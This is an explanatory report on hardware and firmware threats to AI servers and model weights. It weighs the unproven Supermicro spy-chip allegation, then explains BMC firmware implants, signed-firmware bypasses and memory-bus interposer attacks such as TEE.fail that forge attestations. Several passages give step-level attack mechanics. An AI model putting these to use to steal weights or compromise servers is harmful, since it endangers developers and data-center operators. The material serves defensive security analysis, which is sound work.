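On July 31, 2025, China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, an accelerator NVIDIA had designed for the Chinese market to comply with US export limits. The regulator pointed to calls by American lawmakers for location tracking in exported chips, and said that US experts had described NVIDIA's tracking and remote shutdown technology as mature. It gave no technical evidence that the H20 contained either technology. NVIDIA denied that its chips had backdoors that would let anyone access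 or control them remotely, and in August it argued publicly against building backdoors or "kill switches" into chips.

The accusation therefore remains unproven. NVIDIA's denial doesn't disprove it, since Crypto AG also gave its customers false assurances. China has a commercial interest in promoting its own chips, and NVIDIA has one in selling the H20.

American policymakers did, however, propose location verification for chips. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. As introduced, it would require exporters, within 180 days of enactment, to equip controlled chips with a way to verify their location, and to report signs of diversion or tampering. In July the White House's AI Action Plan also recommended exploring location verification. Reuters reported in December 2025 that NVIDIA had built optional software that could estimate the location of its chips, starting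 with Blackwell.

Such a check can work without a satellite receiver. A trusted server sends the chip an unpredictable message, and the chip signs it with a secret key and replies. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometers in a millisecond, so a reply that arrives 10 milliseconds after the server sent its message proves that the chip is within 1,500 kilometers of the server. Delays in cables and equipment make the estimate rougher, but using several servers in different places can narrow down the chip's location.

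This can expose a smuggled chip that is switched on in the wrong country. It would not expose an interdiction like the NSA's, in which the buyer receives the genuine chip at the expected address but something has been added to the server. It also would not record a detour if the server was switched off at the time.

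## Did spies put chips on Supermicro server boards?

The best-known claim of tampering at a server factory concerns Supermicro, a California company whose products include AI servers. In October 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese spies had added tiny chips to Supermicro's circuit boards. Supermicro, Apple and Amazon denied the report, and no one had publicly shown one of the chips by the time Bloomberg returned to the story in 2021. Researchers have built similar implants, which shows that the attack is technically plausible but not that it happened.

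### What Bloomberg reported

Jordan Robertson and Michael Riley published *The Big Hack* on October 4, 2018. *China's Military Reportedly Snuck Spy Chips Onto Hardware Used by U.S. Warships* (Meyer, 2018) summarized the story that day, saying that the Chinese military had hidden chips on Supermicro motherboards, the main circuit boards of servers, while factories in China were making them. *Modchips of the State*, a conference talk by the security researcher Hudson later that year, described the alleged chip as not much bigger than a grain of rice and similar in appearance to a signal conditioning coupler, a harmless component. According to the story, the spies had connected it to the server's baseboard management controller (BMC).

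According to Bloomberg, Amazon found the chips in 2015 on servers from Elemental Technologies, a company it was considering buying, and Apple found others that summer and told the FBI. Bloomberg also reported that almost 30 companies were affected, including a major bank and several government contractors, and that in one case the chip was thin enough to fit between the layers of the board.

Bloomberg said it had 17 anonymous sources for these claims, including six current and former national security officials, three Apple insiders and two people at Amazon's cloud business, AWS. In a statement quoted by Fortune (2018), Bloomberg said the 17 had confirmed the altered hardware "and other elements of the attacks", so the count doesn't show how many had first-hand knowledge of a chip. The claim about a chip between the layers came from one person who had seen pictures. In a follow-up story,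 Bloomberg reported that a US telecommunications company had found a different implant, built into a Supermicro server's network card.

Robertson and Riley published a second investigation, *The Long Hack*, on February 12, 2021. According to Data Center Dynamics, it claimed that the US Department of Defense found in 2010 that thousands of its servers were sending network data to China because of something hidden in chips on Supermicro boards. It also claimed that Intel had a similar incident in 2014 and that the FBI began monitoring a small group of Supermicro employees in 2012. Bloomberg did not accuse Supermicro itself of wrongdoing. The theory was that China had infiltrated the company or one of its manufacturers.

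This time some sources gave their names, but several of them were passing on what officials had told them. One security executive said the US Air Force had briefed him about a chip designed into the finished board, but would not say where he worked at the time. Some of the new material seems to have concerned software, since Supermicro mentioned in its reply an old website for downloading updates. Bloomberg said its 2018 report had captured only part of a longer story, but Hackett (2021) pointed out in *Bloomberg’s ‘big hack’ sequel only raises more questions* that the sequel did not try to strengthen the claims about Apple and Amazon.

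### The denials

Apple (2018) said it had never found malicious chips in any server, had never contacted the FBI about such an incident, and was not under a gag order. It also disputed details such as how many Supermicro servers one of its businesses used (about 2,000, it said, not 7,000). Apple's best guess was that Bloomberg had confused the story with a 2016 incident in which Apple found an infected driver (software that operates hardware) on one Supermicro server in a lab. Apple had concluded that the infection was accidental.

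AWS's security chief, Steve Schmidt, wrote in *Setting the Record Straight on Bloomberg BusinessWeek’s Erroneous Article* that Amazon had never found modified hardware in Elemental's servers or its own. Before buying Elemental, Amazon had paid one outside firm to assess its security, and the firm reported no problem with the chips. Schmidt also denied that Amazon had discovered malicious chips in a Beijing data center and sold the equipment to get rid of them.

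All three companies had commercial reasons to deny the story. But Apple and Amazon made specific statements that a single document could have disproved, and Apple repeated its denial in a letter to Congress, where lying would have carried legal risks. A few employees may have known about a secret investigation when the people writing the statements did not. Apple said it had asked many teams and found no one who had heard of such an investigation.

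Government agencies were less categorical. The US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said they had no reason to doubt the companies. Supermicro (2021) collected later statements from American officials. The director of national intelligence reported seeing no evidence that anyone had manipulated Supermicro's products, and the FBI director warned people to be careful what they read. The NSA called itself "befuddled" in 2018 and said in January 2021 that it could not confirm Bloomberg's new claims either. These officials ran the agencies most likely to know about the attack, though they did not rule it out.

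Supermicro also hired an investigations firm, Nardello & Co, which found no malicious hardware. This evidence is useful but limited, because Supermicro paid for the work and tests on some boards can't show that every board sold in 2015 was clean.

Bloomberg stood by its reporting, citing more than a year of work and over 100 interviews, and retracted neither article. Hackett thought the best critique of the second article came from Matt Tait, a security researcher at the University of Texas. Tait argued that third- and fourth-hand accounts could not support such a large claim against so many blunt denials, and that Bloomberg should publish any documents it had.

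### Could such an implant work?

Supermicro's chief executive, Charles Liang, told customers that it would be practically impossible for an outsider to add a chip that could communicate with the BMC, because no outsider knew the board's full design. Hudson built an implant for a Supermicro board using the public data sheet for one standard component, which showed that an attacker needs to know much less than the full design.

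A BMC reads its firmware from a separate memory chip each time it starts. On this board, the data passes through a resistor with an area of about one square millimeter. Hudson replaced the resistor with his device, which could change the data on its way to the BMC. The device had no power supply of its own and could only turn ones into zeros, so it changed data coming from an empty part of the memory, where every bit was a one. The BMC then ran Hudson's short program, which only printed a message.

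The implant was unreliable. In the written version of *Modchips of the State*, Hudson said it worked in about 1 in 80 attempts on real hardware, down from the 1 in 8 he had given on stage. It worked about half the time on a simulated board. It was also slightly larger than the resistor and needed wires to a second chip. Hudson gave no cost, but he argued that a well-funded attacker could easily make it smaller and more reliable, since a simple modern processor would fit in the resistor's space.

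In 2019, Monta Elkins of the security company Foxguard added a different implant, a chip five millimeters square, to a Cisco firewall, a device that filters network traffic. *Adding a Hardware Backdoor to a Networked Computer* (Schneier, 2019) reports that Elkins used a $150 soldering tool, a $40 microscope and chips that cost $2 each. According to *Soldering spy chips inside firewalls is now a cheap hack, shows researcher* (Sophos News, 2019), the chip impersonated an administrator connected directly to the firewall once it had started. The chip then used the password recovery feature to create a new administrator account, which an attacker could use to allow remote access or turn off the firewall's protections.

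A third demonstration is closer to Bloomberg's story about the telecommunications company. Hackaday's *Building a Proof of Concept Hardware Implant* (2018) describes a small circuit that sent data through a server's network card without the server's monitoring software detecting it. The researcher used a development board and did not resolve how to hide a chip on the card.

An attacker may not need to add a chip if altered firmware can do much the same thing. Joe FitzPatrick, a hardware security trainer whom Bloomberg had quoted in 2018, argued in Securing Hardware's *Hardware Implants* that an attacker could carry out most of the alleged attack in the BMC's firmware, just as stealthily and for far less money. NCC Group's *Much Ado About Hardware Implants* agrees that changing the firmware is easier, but notes that an auditor could discover the change by removing the memory chip and comparing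 its contents with a clean copy. This check would miss Hudson's implant, which leaves the data stored in the chip unchanged. An attacker who expected careful inspection would therefore have some reason to prefer hardware.

None of these experiments tested the hardest part of Bloomberg's account, which was getting the chips through a factory. Hudson visited circuit board makers in China and learned that they scan each layer against the design and test the electrical connections. A chip between the layers would have to pass both checks, and X-rays could still reveal it. Altered boards could also go to customers the spies had no interest in, who might find the chip. FitzPatrick could not explain how millions of boards could all try to contact the same server without anyone noticing.

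Hudson thought interdiction suited this kind of implant better, partly because it leaves more doubt about who was responsible. A server intercepted in transit could have been opened at several points on its route, while a chip sealed inside a board must have been put there at the factory.

### What the lack of evidence shows

Schneier (2018), in *That Bloomberg Supply-Chain-Hack Story*, found the attack plausible but did not believe the report. He argued that if someone had put chips on motherboards in large numbers, a photo of one would already have appeared. More than two years later, Hackett was still asking why no chip had turned up. By then Schneier had changed his mind. In February 2021, his *Chinese Supply-Chain Attack on Computer Systems* treated Bloomberg's second report as credible, although no photo had appeared.

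People who take the allegation seriously can reply that covert implants rarely become public. The secret 2009 US intelligence report that The Intercept published attributed this partly to victims' and investigators' unwillingness to report incidents. The server implants in the NSA's catalog, for example, were about five years old when the catalog leaked in December 2013. According to *The Tao of Hardware*, before that year the public knew of malicious hardware implants mainly from modified game consoles.

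This explains how a real operation could stay hidden, but it can't make it more likely that one happened. Suppose someone who has read the reports and the denials thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the attack happened. If a real attack had a 90 percent chance of leaving no public physical evidence, the absence of such evidence should lower the estimate to about 18 percent. If that chance were only 10 percent, the estimate should fall to about 2 percent. Even if a real attack were certain to leave no such evidence, the estimate would at most stay at 20 percent.

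One altered server in a government building might never come to light, but Bloomberg described chips at almost 30 companies, and after its article many groups took their machines apart to look for the chips. The public should therefore have had a fairly good chance of seeing one.

However, an inspector might not recognize an implant. Supermicro leaves spare places on its boards to fit different components, which makes it hard for an outsider to tell what belongs there. When the security company River Loop took one of the boards apart, it found a part where the design called only for a test point. X-rays showed it was a harmless inductor. FitzPatrick adds that manufacturers often put two chips in one package for ordinary reasons, and that inexperienced observers mistake these packages for implants.

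Such mistakes could also explain how sincere sources came to describe an attack that never happened. In 2018, FitzPatrick was confident that the story had some truth to it, but he suspected that details had been garbled as they passed from person to person. He doubted, for example, that the chip looked like the coupler in Bloomberg's illustration, because that part is meant for phones and would look suspicious on a server board.

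In an interview quoted in Boing Boing's *Proof-of-concept supply-chain poisoning* (2019), Elkins said that if he could do this, someone with hundreds of millions of dollars had been doing it for a while. The leaked NSA catalog makes this reasonable to believe about intelligence agencies in general, but it gives no reason to think that China altered Supermicro's boards.

Bloomberg's account of spy chips at Apple and Amazon is more likely wrong than right, based on the public evidence. The evidence for some lesser incident involving Supermicro equipment is stronger, since Apple admits it found an infected driver.

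### How the allegation entered threat catalogs

Security teams may come across the story in reference works that leave out much of this dispute. MITRE's *CAPEC-520*, an entry in its public list of attack patterns, covers counterfeit components that an attacker adds during a product's assembly. One of its two examples states that in 2018 "it was discovered" that Chinese spies had used a malicious microchip to infiltrate US agencies and companies. Its only source is Bloomberg's 2018 article. The entry does not mention the denials, although MITRE revised its examples in February 2022, more than three years after they were issued.

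The example also gets the story wrong by describing Elemental as the company that sold the altered servers to Apple. Apple says it bought its Supermicro servers from Supermicro. The example never names Supermicro, so readers must follow the reference to learn which company was involved.

RAND is more careful, writing in Appendix A of its report that China's supply-chain attacks on computer hardware "allegedly provide access" to the servers of top US companies and government suppliers. Read strictly, the sentence presents the access as an allegation but the attacks as fact. RAND cites The Intercept's review of leaked intelligence documents, which opens with Bloomberg's story and says the story may be completely or partly wrong. The documents don't address Bloomberg's specific claims, but they include a 2009 judgment by US intelligence agencies that China was "probably" conducting supply-chain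 operations, which is less certain than RAND's wording.

A third catalog, hosted by NATO's cyber defense center in Estonia, gives the fullest account. Prucková's *SuperMicro supply chain breach (since 2010)* includes Supermicro's denial and audit, and says that the boards "reportedly" had an extra chip. But it calls the case a breach in its title and states without qualification that the attackers took military data from the Department of Defense.

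| Catalog | How it presents the claim | What it cites | The denials |
|---|---|---|---|
| MITRE | As a discovery | Bloomberg, 2018 | Left out |
| RAND | As an allegation about access | The Intercept, 2019 | Left out, but described in the cited article |
| Prucková | As a breach, with some hedging | Both Bloomberg investigations and Supermicro | Included |

The error matters less for RAND's list than for MITRE's. RAND has better evidence for the same attack vector, including the secret purchase of Crypto AG, and would lose little by dropping the sentence. MITRE has no well-documented replacement among the NSA's interceptions, because the NSA altered equipment in transit, after it had been assembled. MITRE could have presented the Supermicro case as hypothetical, as it does with its other example, a counterfeit network card that lets an attacker's traffic through a firewall. It rates this kind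 of attack as low in likelihood and high in severity, which is reasonable even without Bloomberg's story.

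## What can tampered firmware do inside an AI server?

Several of the NSA's tools and Hudson's implant were meant to make a server run altered firmware. An attacker who controls firmware may be able to take over the whole server. Whether the attacker can then get the weights depends mainly on how the owner protects the encryption keys.

### How a server starts

Most parts of a server run their own firmware. The draft *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* (Regenscheid, 2017) from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) estimates that one machine may contain tens or hundreds of small programmable controllers, including some in power supplies and fans. NIST published the final version in May 2018.

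A server starts in roughly this order:

1. The BMC starts as soon as the machine has electricity, before anyone turns on the server itself. It has its own processor, memory, flash storage and operating system.
2. When someone turns the server on, the main processor runs the system firmware (UEFI, or BIOS on older machines), usually from a flash chip on the board.
3. The network cards, drives and accelerators run their own firmware. Some also supply a short program that the main processor runs during startup.
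4. The system firmware starts a loader, which starts the operating system.
5. Security software and the program that loads the model start last.

AI servers have even more firmware. The DGX H100, an NVIDIA server with eight accelerators, has a second management controller for the accelerator board and a separate security chip.

Code that runs early in the boot process can change whatever runs later. Security software starts near the end of that process, relies on the layers beneath it for information about the machine, and does not run on the BMC. Reinstalling the operating system or replacing the server's drives doesn't remove tampered BMC firmware, because the BMC keeps its firmware on a separate chip.

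Even a firmware update may not remove an implant, because a compromised BMC can report any firmware version the attacker chooses. In the conference talk *Lights Out*, Moore (2026) cites iLOBleed, malware that researchers found in the BMCs of HPE servers in 2021. It faked firmware upgrades, stayed in place, and could erase the server's drives on command.

Malicious firmware can also remain on a rented cloud server after one customer leaves and the next moves in. The firmware security company Eclypsium demonstrated this in 2019 with BMC firmware, in an attack it called CloudBorne, according to its *A Historic First*. SecurityWeek's *AI Data Centers Are Being Built Faster Than They Can Be Secured* notes that cloud providers reassign GPU servers between unrelated customers, so AI developers face this risk when they rent whole machines.

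### From the BMC to the weights

A BMC lets its administrator do most of what someone standing at the machine could do. With one login, the administrator can see the screen, type on the keyboard, switch the power on and off, choose what the server boots from and update its firmware.

NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* reports that the company's own security researchers found 18 flaws in a BMC firmware package common in data centers and wrote working attacks for nine of them. From the BMC, they changed the server's startup settings and got a command line on its operating system without a password. They could then read the files on its drive because the files weren't encrypted.

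Secure Boot, which lets only signed startup code run, was off on that machine. The researchers said that if it had been on, an attacker could have used the BMC to turn it off, unless the owner had set a password on the system firmware. They also confirmed that writing directly to the server's flash chip from the BMC could disable it.

Some BMCs can read the server's memory directly, without the operating system detecting it. Moore describes how researchers trying to help victims of NotPetya, a destructive piece of malware, used this ability in 2019 to recover its encryption keys from a locked HPE server. A thief could look for the key to a set of encrypted weights in the same way.

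This attack is harder on other hardware. In a second talk, Moore reported only partial success with BMC chips from ASPEED, which Supermicro and others use. Some could reach only the first four gigabytes of memory, and a newer chip allowed writing to memory but not reading it. The server's IOMMU, a hardware filter that limits which memory each device can use, also hindered the attack, although Moore found ways to turn it off on some machines.

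Suppose an attacker controls the BMC of a server that is about to load encrypted model weights. To read them, the attacker needs the key. If the key management system (KMS) authenticates the server only by a password stored on it, the attacker can restart the server with an altered operating system and use the password to get the key. If the KMS requires an attestation, the altered system should fail the check, and the KMS should withhold the key. Confidential computing should also protect the weights if the attacker uses the BMC to take over the operating system while the model is running.

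An attacker who reads the weights must still send them out. A BMC often has its own network port, so a limit on outbound traffic that covers only the main network would miss data sent through that port. At one gigabit per second, a management port could carry the 1.56 terabytes of Kimi K3 in about three and a half hours, though a BMC's small processor may not send data that fast. The Foundation for American Innovation recommends treating the management network as "Tier-0", the most sensitive level. For a developer worried about theft, that should include limiting outbound traffic from that network.

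Tampered firmware inside an accelerator would be more dangerous than a tampered BMC, because the accelerator decrypts the weights. A BMC may offer a route toward the accelerator. The UAE Cyber Security Council describes a flaw, CVE-2024-0114, in servers with eight of NVIDIA's Hopper accelerators that let a BMC administrator take over the accelerator board's own controller. The flaw was rated 8.1 out of 10 on CVSS, a common severity scale. NVIDIA fixed it, but Mondoo's *CVE-2025-23337* describes a similar flaw, rated 6.7, in the newer GB200, GB300 and B300 systems.

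Both descriptions list "information disclosure" as a possible result without specifying what information. The flaws therefore show that an attacker can get from the BMC to a controller next to the accelerators, but not that the attacker can read the weights in the accelerators' memory.

### Flaws that attackers have used or could use

Many server makers use MegaRAC, BMC firmware from the American company AMI. In March 2025 Eclypsium disclosed a flaw in it, CVE-2024-54085, that let an attacker log in remotely without a password by making a request appear to come from the server itself. The flaw had the maximum severity score of 10. The Stack lists Asus, ASRock, HPE, Gigabyte, NetApp and Lenovo among the makers of affected servers.

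AMI released patches on March 11, according to Greenbone, a security company. On June 25 the US cybersecurity agency, CISA (2025), added the flaw to its list of flaws that attackers are known to be using. It was the first BMC flaw on the list, and NIST's *CVE-2024-54085* lists July 16 as the deadline for fixing it. CISA did not name the attackers or their victims, so the listing is good evidence that someone used the flaw, but not that anyone used it against AI servers.

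Supermicro's flaws had lower severity scores, but they undermined an important defense by letting an attacker install altered firmware that passed the signature check. The attacker first needed administrator access to the BMC, or had to trick an administrator into installing a malicious file.

The check used a table in the uploaded file to determine which parts of the firmware the signature covered. An attacker could move the genuine code to an unused part of the file, change the table to point there, and put malicious code where the genuine code had been. The signature would still match because the BMC would check the genuine code but run the malicious code.

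NVIDIA's researchers found the original flaw, and Supermicro announced a fix in January 2025. *Broken Trust* (Ivanov, 2025) explains how the security company Binarly bypassed the fix on one server board, the X12STW-F, and found a similar flaw on another, the X13SEM-F. The Hacker News (2025) gives their severity scores as 6.6 and 6.4. Supermicro patched both, and Binarly bypassed those patches too. Ivanov (2026) judged in *Have you patched?* that the next patches, in January 2026, solved the problem.

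For at least a year, these flaws meant that a valid signature on these boards did not prove the firmware was genuine. No one has shown that spies used any of them, and they are not evidence for Bloomberg's story about spy chips. In September 2025, CISA knew of no attacks using the X12STW-F flaw, according to GCVE (2025), a public database of flaws.

Researchers can now search for such flaws on a large scale. Moore used several AI models to examine 282 firmware versions from 40 vendors in about a month and confirmed 123 flaws. The results also cover NVIDIA's BlueField-3, a network card with its own processor. In a sample of about 130,000 management devices on companies' internal networks, an attacker could break into nearly 30 percent without credentials, up from about 8 percent before the new findings. A careful AI developer should do better than the average company, but attackers can use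 the same AI models to look for flaws.

### The same implant by different routes

A malicious program in a BMC works the same way however it got there. The NSA, for example, could install its implant for Dell servers over a network or by intercepting the servers in shipment.

| Route | What the attacker needs | What can block it |
|---|---|---|
| Interdiction | The shipment, for long enough to open it | Hiding the destination, inspection on arrival |
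| A technician's hands | Brief access to the flash chip inside the server | Locked racks, escorts |
| The management network | A BMC password, or a flaw like AMI's | An isolated network, prompt patches |
| The server's operating system | Administrator control of the server | Turning off the direct channel to the BMC |
| An official update | The supplier's signing key or help from inside the company | Strict control of the key, review of new code |

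Attackers can reach the BMC through the server's operating system, a route that is easy to overlook. Some BMCs accept commands from their own server without a password, so a hacker who has broken into the server over the internet can alter the BMC's firmware and keep access after the owner reinstalls everything else. Moore recommends turning this channel off. A faulty or counterfeit part can offer another route, since the internal connection that links the BMC to network cards, power supplies and accelerators often does not check what is attached to it.

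An accurate description of an attack should therefore record the route and the effect separately, especially since they need different remedies. Patching AMI's flaw closes one route but doesn't remove an implant that is already installed. Replacing the server removes the implant, but an attacker could install another by the same route.

### Checking the firmware itself

A firmware check can catch an implant however it was installed. NIST's guidelines group these defenses into protection, detection and recovery. All three depend on a root of trust, a component that the rest of the system must rely on because, in Regenscheid's words, "its misbehavior cannot be detected". It is often a security chip or code that no one can change after manufacture.

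The main protection against tampered firmware is to accept only signed updates. The manufacturer computes a hash of the new firmware and signs it with a private key. The hash is a short number that changes if anything in the firmware changes. The device checks the signature with the matching public key and refuses the update if the check fails. Old versions with known flaws also have valid signatures, so the device must refuse to install them. Ivanov found in 2025 that the X13SEM-F would accept an older version.

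Servers can use measured boot to detect tampered firmware. The root of trust computes the hash of the first piece of firmware before that firmware runs. That firmware does the same for the next piece, and so on up to the operating system. A security chip stores the hashes in a way that later code cannot undo. This leaves a record of what the server loaded, but it does not block anything from loading.

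Attestation lets someone outside the server check this record. The security chip signs the hashes and sends them to a separate computer, which compares them with reference values, the hashes of the firmware the operator expects. If the hashes differ, the operator can keep the server off the network or withhold the key to the weights. Edery, King and colleagues (2020), in *Common Security Threats v1.0*, add that a device must attest again after every restart, because otherwise it could pass the check and then restart with different code. They wrote the list for the Open Compute Project, which publishes shared designs for data center hardware.

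These checks cover only what the designers included. On the X13SEM-F, the root of trust checked the BMC's first startup code but not the main part of its operating system, so Binarly's altered version ran even with the root of trust turned on. A hash taken at startup also doesn't show what happens afterward. An attacker could use a flaw like AMI's to take over a BMC an hour after it passed the check, and the firmware on its flash chip would still match the expected hash.

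Recovery means restoring a good copy of the firmware. Edery and colleagues want that copy kept off the main flash chip, because an attacker could overwrite both the installed firmware and the good copy if they were stored together. Regenscheid warns that the restored version may contain the flaw that let the attacker in, and that overwriting the bad firmware can destroy the evidence.

### An attacker with the signing key or a fake chip

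A well-resourced attacker might steal the key that a supplier uses to sign its firmware, or replace the chip that does the measuring.

| Defense | Attacker has the supplier's signing key | Attacker replaces the measuring chip |
|---|---|---|
| Signed updates | The device accepts malicious firmware | The fake can approve any firmware, if the same chip checks signatures |
| Measured boot | The chip still records the malicious firmware's hash | The fake records any hash the attacker chooses |
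| Attestation | The operator sees a hash that matches no approved version | The operator sees a device it does not recognize |
| Recovery | The good copy works until the attacker installs the bad one again | The owner must replace the hardware |

Attestation is the strongest defense against a stolen supplier signing key, but only if the operator keeps a list of exact approved firmware versions. An operator that accepts anything with the supplier's signature will accept the malicious firmware too. The stolen key may also let the attacker update the root of trust's own firmware, and then none of its measurements can be trusted.

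A corrupt supplier is even harder to defend against. A company controlled by an intelligence service, as Crypto AG was, could release malicious firmware as an official version and publish matching reference values. Every check would pass, and the buyer could find the problem only by having the code examined independently. The Foundation for American Innovation notes that buyers of AI hardware have little bargaining power because there are few suppliers, so many buyers may be unable to insist on an independent examination.

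A supplier that learns its signing key was stolen can revoke it and issue a new one, but every device must then be updated to reject the old key. Ivanov found that Supermicro was still using the same signing key in January 2026. No one is known to have stolen it, but the earlier, flawed firmware versions still carry valid signatures, so only the other checks in the new firmware block them.

A fake chip would lack the unique secret key that each genuine root of trust should hold. If an attacker swaps the chip after installation, the server will fail to prove its identity. But if the attacker swaps it before delivery, the buyer may register the fake as genuine. Manufacturers could make this harder by sending buyers a list of the genuine chips' identities separately from the shipment.

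An attacker can also leave the genuine chip in place and interfere with its connections. An implant like Hudson's, which changes data on its way from the flash chip, could in principle send clean firmware to the measuring chip and then an altered version to the BMC. Researchers have forged attestations using secret keys extracted through the memory connections of running servers, so even a valid signature from genuine hardware is not conclusive.

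Edery and colleagues did not defend against attacks on these connections, and they assumed a secure factory and limited physical access to the server. Those assumptions exclude the NSA's interceptions and much of what a dishonest technician could do. The *Threat Model* from OpenPRoT, a project developing open-source firmware for roots of trust, includes physical and side-channel attacks. However, companies that use the firmware are responsible for showing, for each threat, that their own hardware can withstand it.

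## What can an attacker learn from a running server by touching it?

In 2025, researchers extracted attestation keys from running servers with cheap devices that recorded the traffic between a processor and its memory. An attacker could use such a key to forge an attestation, which may be enough to get the key that decrypts a model's weights. The researchers did not copy a model's weights this way.

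### What confidential computing promises

Under confidential computing, the processor encrypts a protected program's memory with keys that the operating system never receives. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) explains that the cloud provider then runs the chip, the chip maker secures it, and the customer controls the data. RAND asks for confidential computing at SL4, the fourth of its five levels of defense.

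Intel's SGX protects a single program or part of one. Intel's newer TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, which is a simulated computer with its own operating system. NVIDIA extends the protection to its GPUs. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* describes a combined arrangement in which the customer checks one signed report from the processor and another from the GPU. The GPU releases the keys for its encrypted session only after this attestation succeeds.

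Neither report shows who has the machine or whether anyone has opened it. An engineer at Ritual, a blockchain company, writes in *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* that before 2025 people could argue that a valid attestation covered these questions too, since no one could impersonate a genuine machine without being detected. Attacks published in autumn 2025 disproved that argument.

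### Equal data, equal ciphertext

The attacks exploit a shortcut in the way server processors encrypt memory. A processor must be able to read any part of its memory quickly, so it encrypts each small block separately. Yuan, Liu and colleagues, in *HyperTheft*, give the formula:

*c* = *P*(*v* ⊕ *m*) ⊕ *m*, where *m* = *T*(*a*)

Here *v* is the data, *a* is its address in memory, and *c* is the ciphertext, the encrypted form that the memory module stores. The function *T* turns the address into a mask *m*, *P* encrypts with the secret key, and ⊕ combines two numbers bit by bit. Nothing in the formula changes over time, so writing the same data to the same address twice produces the same ciphertext, a property called deterministic encryption.

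Someone watching the memory can recognize ciphertext they have seen before, even though they can't decrypt it. Suppose a program stores either "yes" or "no" at one address. An observer who knows which one it stored once can recognize that answer whenever the same ciphertext appears again.

SGX on older desktop processors avoided the problem by mixing in a value that changed with every write. Chuang, Seto and colleagues explain in *Poster*, a summary of the TEE.fail attack, that Intel gave this up on servers to increase the protected memory from 512 megabytes to one terabyte. A large AI model needs that extra memory, so going back to the old design would not be a simple fix.

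### How TEE.fail works

Researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix disclosed the TEE.fail attack on October 28, 2025. They used an interposer, a device that fits between a memory module and its slot and copies the signals passing through it to a recording instrument.

In 2020, *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus*, by Lee, Jung and colleagues, had already shown that someone watching the memory bus could learn which addresses a protected program used. Equipment for this kind of attack reportedly cost about $170,000. The TEE.fail team built a working setup for under $1,000, using second-hand parts, tweezers and simple soldering irons. Theirs was also the first such attack on DDR5, the memory in recent servers.

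On an Intel server, the attack goes roughly like this:

1. The attackers modify the kernel, the core of the operating system, so that the data they want passes through the one memory channel they can record. A server with SGX or TDX turned on has at least 16 channels.
2. They make the processor fetch this data from the memory modules instead of its internal cache, and they control the protected program's progress so that they record the right moment.
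3. They have Intel's own enclave on the machine sign something. To do so, the enclave uses a secret one-time number. It works through the number a few bits at a time, using each group of bits to pick an entry from a small table in memory.
4. The attackers build a dictionary of the ciphertexts for the table's entries. When the enclave picks an entry, they look up its ciphertext and learn the bits.
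5. Once they have the whole one-time number, they can calculate the enclave's private key from the signature.

If the enclave handled five bits at a time, for example, the table would have 32 entries, and 52 lookups would reveal a 256-bit number. The attackers need to record only one signing operation. The Ritual engineer estimates that the whole attack takes about 15 minutes.

The stolen key is valuable because Intel has certified it, and both SGX and TDX attestation depend on it. With the key, the team could sign any report they liked, on any computer, without using Intel's protections. The reports passed at Intel's highest trust level, which is supposed to mean that the machine is genuine and fully updated.

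On AMD's hardware, the team extracted signing keys from OpenSSL, a common encryption library, while it ran inside a protected virtual machine, but did not report extracting AMD's attestation key. Sakurai (2026) notes in *TEE Anchor* that SGX and TDX keep their attestation keys in main memory, where this kind of attack can reach them. AMD's newest server chips have a feature, Ciphertext Hiding, that stops the host's software from reading a virtual machine's encrypted memory, but it does not hide the signals traveling to the memory modules.

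An attacker can also skip attestation and take an application's key directly. The team did this to Secret Network, a blockchain system that gives every participating server the same master key. They extracted a private key from one server's enclave and used it to obtain the master key. An AI developer that gives hundreds of servers the same key to the weights would face a similar risk, because the attacker could choose whichever server was easiest to reach.

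### Passing off an unprotected GPU as a protected one

TEE.fail showed that an attacker can present a genuine NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own, without breaking the encryption inside NVIDIA's accelerators or extracting their keys. Customers rely on the processor's protected software to identify the GPU they are using, so the forged processor report made the false combination believable. The researchers then ran GPU work with no protection while passing both the processor and GPU checks. The attack worked on several applications, including a front end for a language model.

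A thief who wants the key to a model's weights could therefore buy a server of an affected type, extract its attestation key in private, and send a forged report to the developer's key management system (KMS). The thief never touches the developer's hardware, but still needs the encrypted weights, a network connection to the KMS, and any other login the KMS requires.

Attacking the developer's own server is harder because the thief needs both physical access to the machine and control of its kernel. A visitor with an interposer but no administrator access could not carry out the attack. A compromised baseboard management controller (BMC) could provide the kernel control. The attack still violates confidential computing's security guarantee, which is supposed to hold even when the kernel is hostile.

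Fitting the interposer normally means shutting the server down and opening it, which the operator may notice. The Ritual engineer calls this a "loud" attack, because someone must get the equipment past the guards, install it, and retrieve the data. Still, an attacker who succeeds once can leave with a key and use it elsewhere.

### Battering RAM and WireTap

Two related attacks became public shortly before TEE.fail. Both work on DDR4, the previous generation of server memory.

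Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue developed WireTap. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reports that they extracted an SGX attestation key with a passive interposer, which reads signals without altering them. TEE.fail extended this work to DDR5 and TDX.

Battering RAM, an attack from KU Leuven and partner universities, uses an active interposer that interferes with the signals. It makes two addresses lead to the same place in memory, so an attacker can reach protected data through an address the processor does not guard. The team had developed a similar attack, BadRAM, in 2024, and Intel and AMD responded with software fixes. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) explains that the new interposer evades the server's startup check for duplicate addresses.

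| | Battering RAM | WireTap | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | DDR4 | DDR4 | DDR5 |
| Method | Active: redirects addresses | Passive: records traffic | Passive: records traffic |
| Equipment cost | Under €50 | Under $1,000 | Under $1,000 |
| Protections attacked | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Intel SGX | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP |
| Main result | Access to protected data | SGX attestation key | Intel attestation key, and signing keys from an AMD virtual machine |

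The WireTap researchers, quoted by The Hacker News (2025), said that their attack mainly breaks confidentiality and that Battering RAM mainly breaks integrity, the assurance that no one has changed the data. The passive attacks are the greater concern for weight theft because they yield keys that work on other machines.

### What the chip makers say

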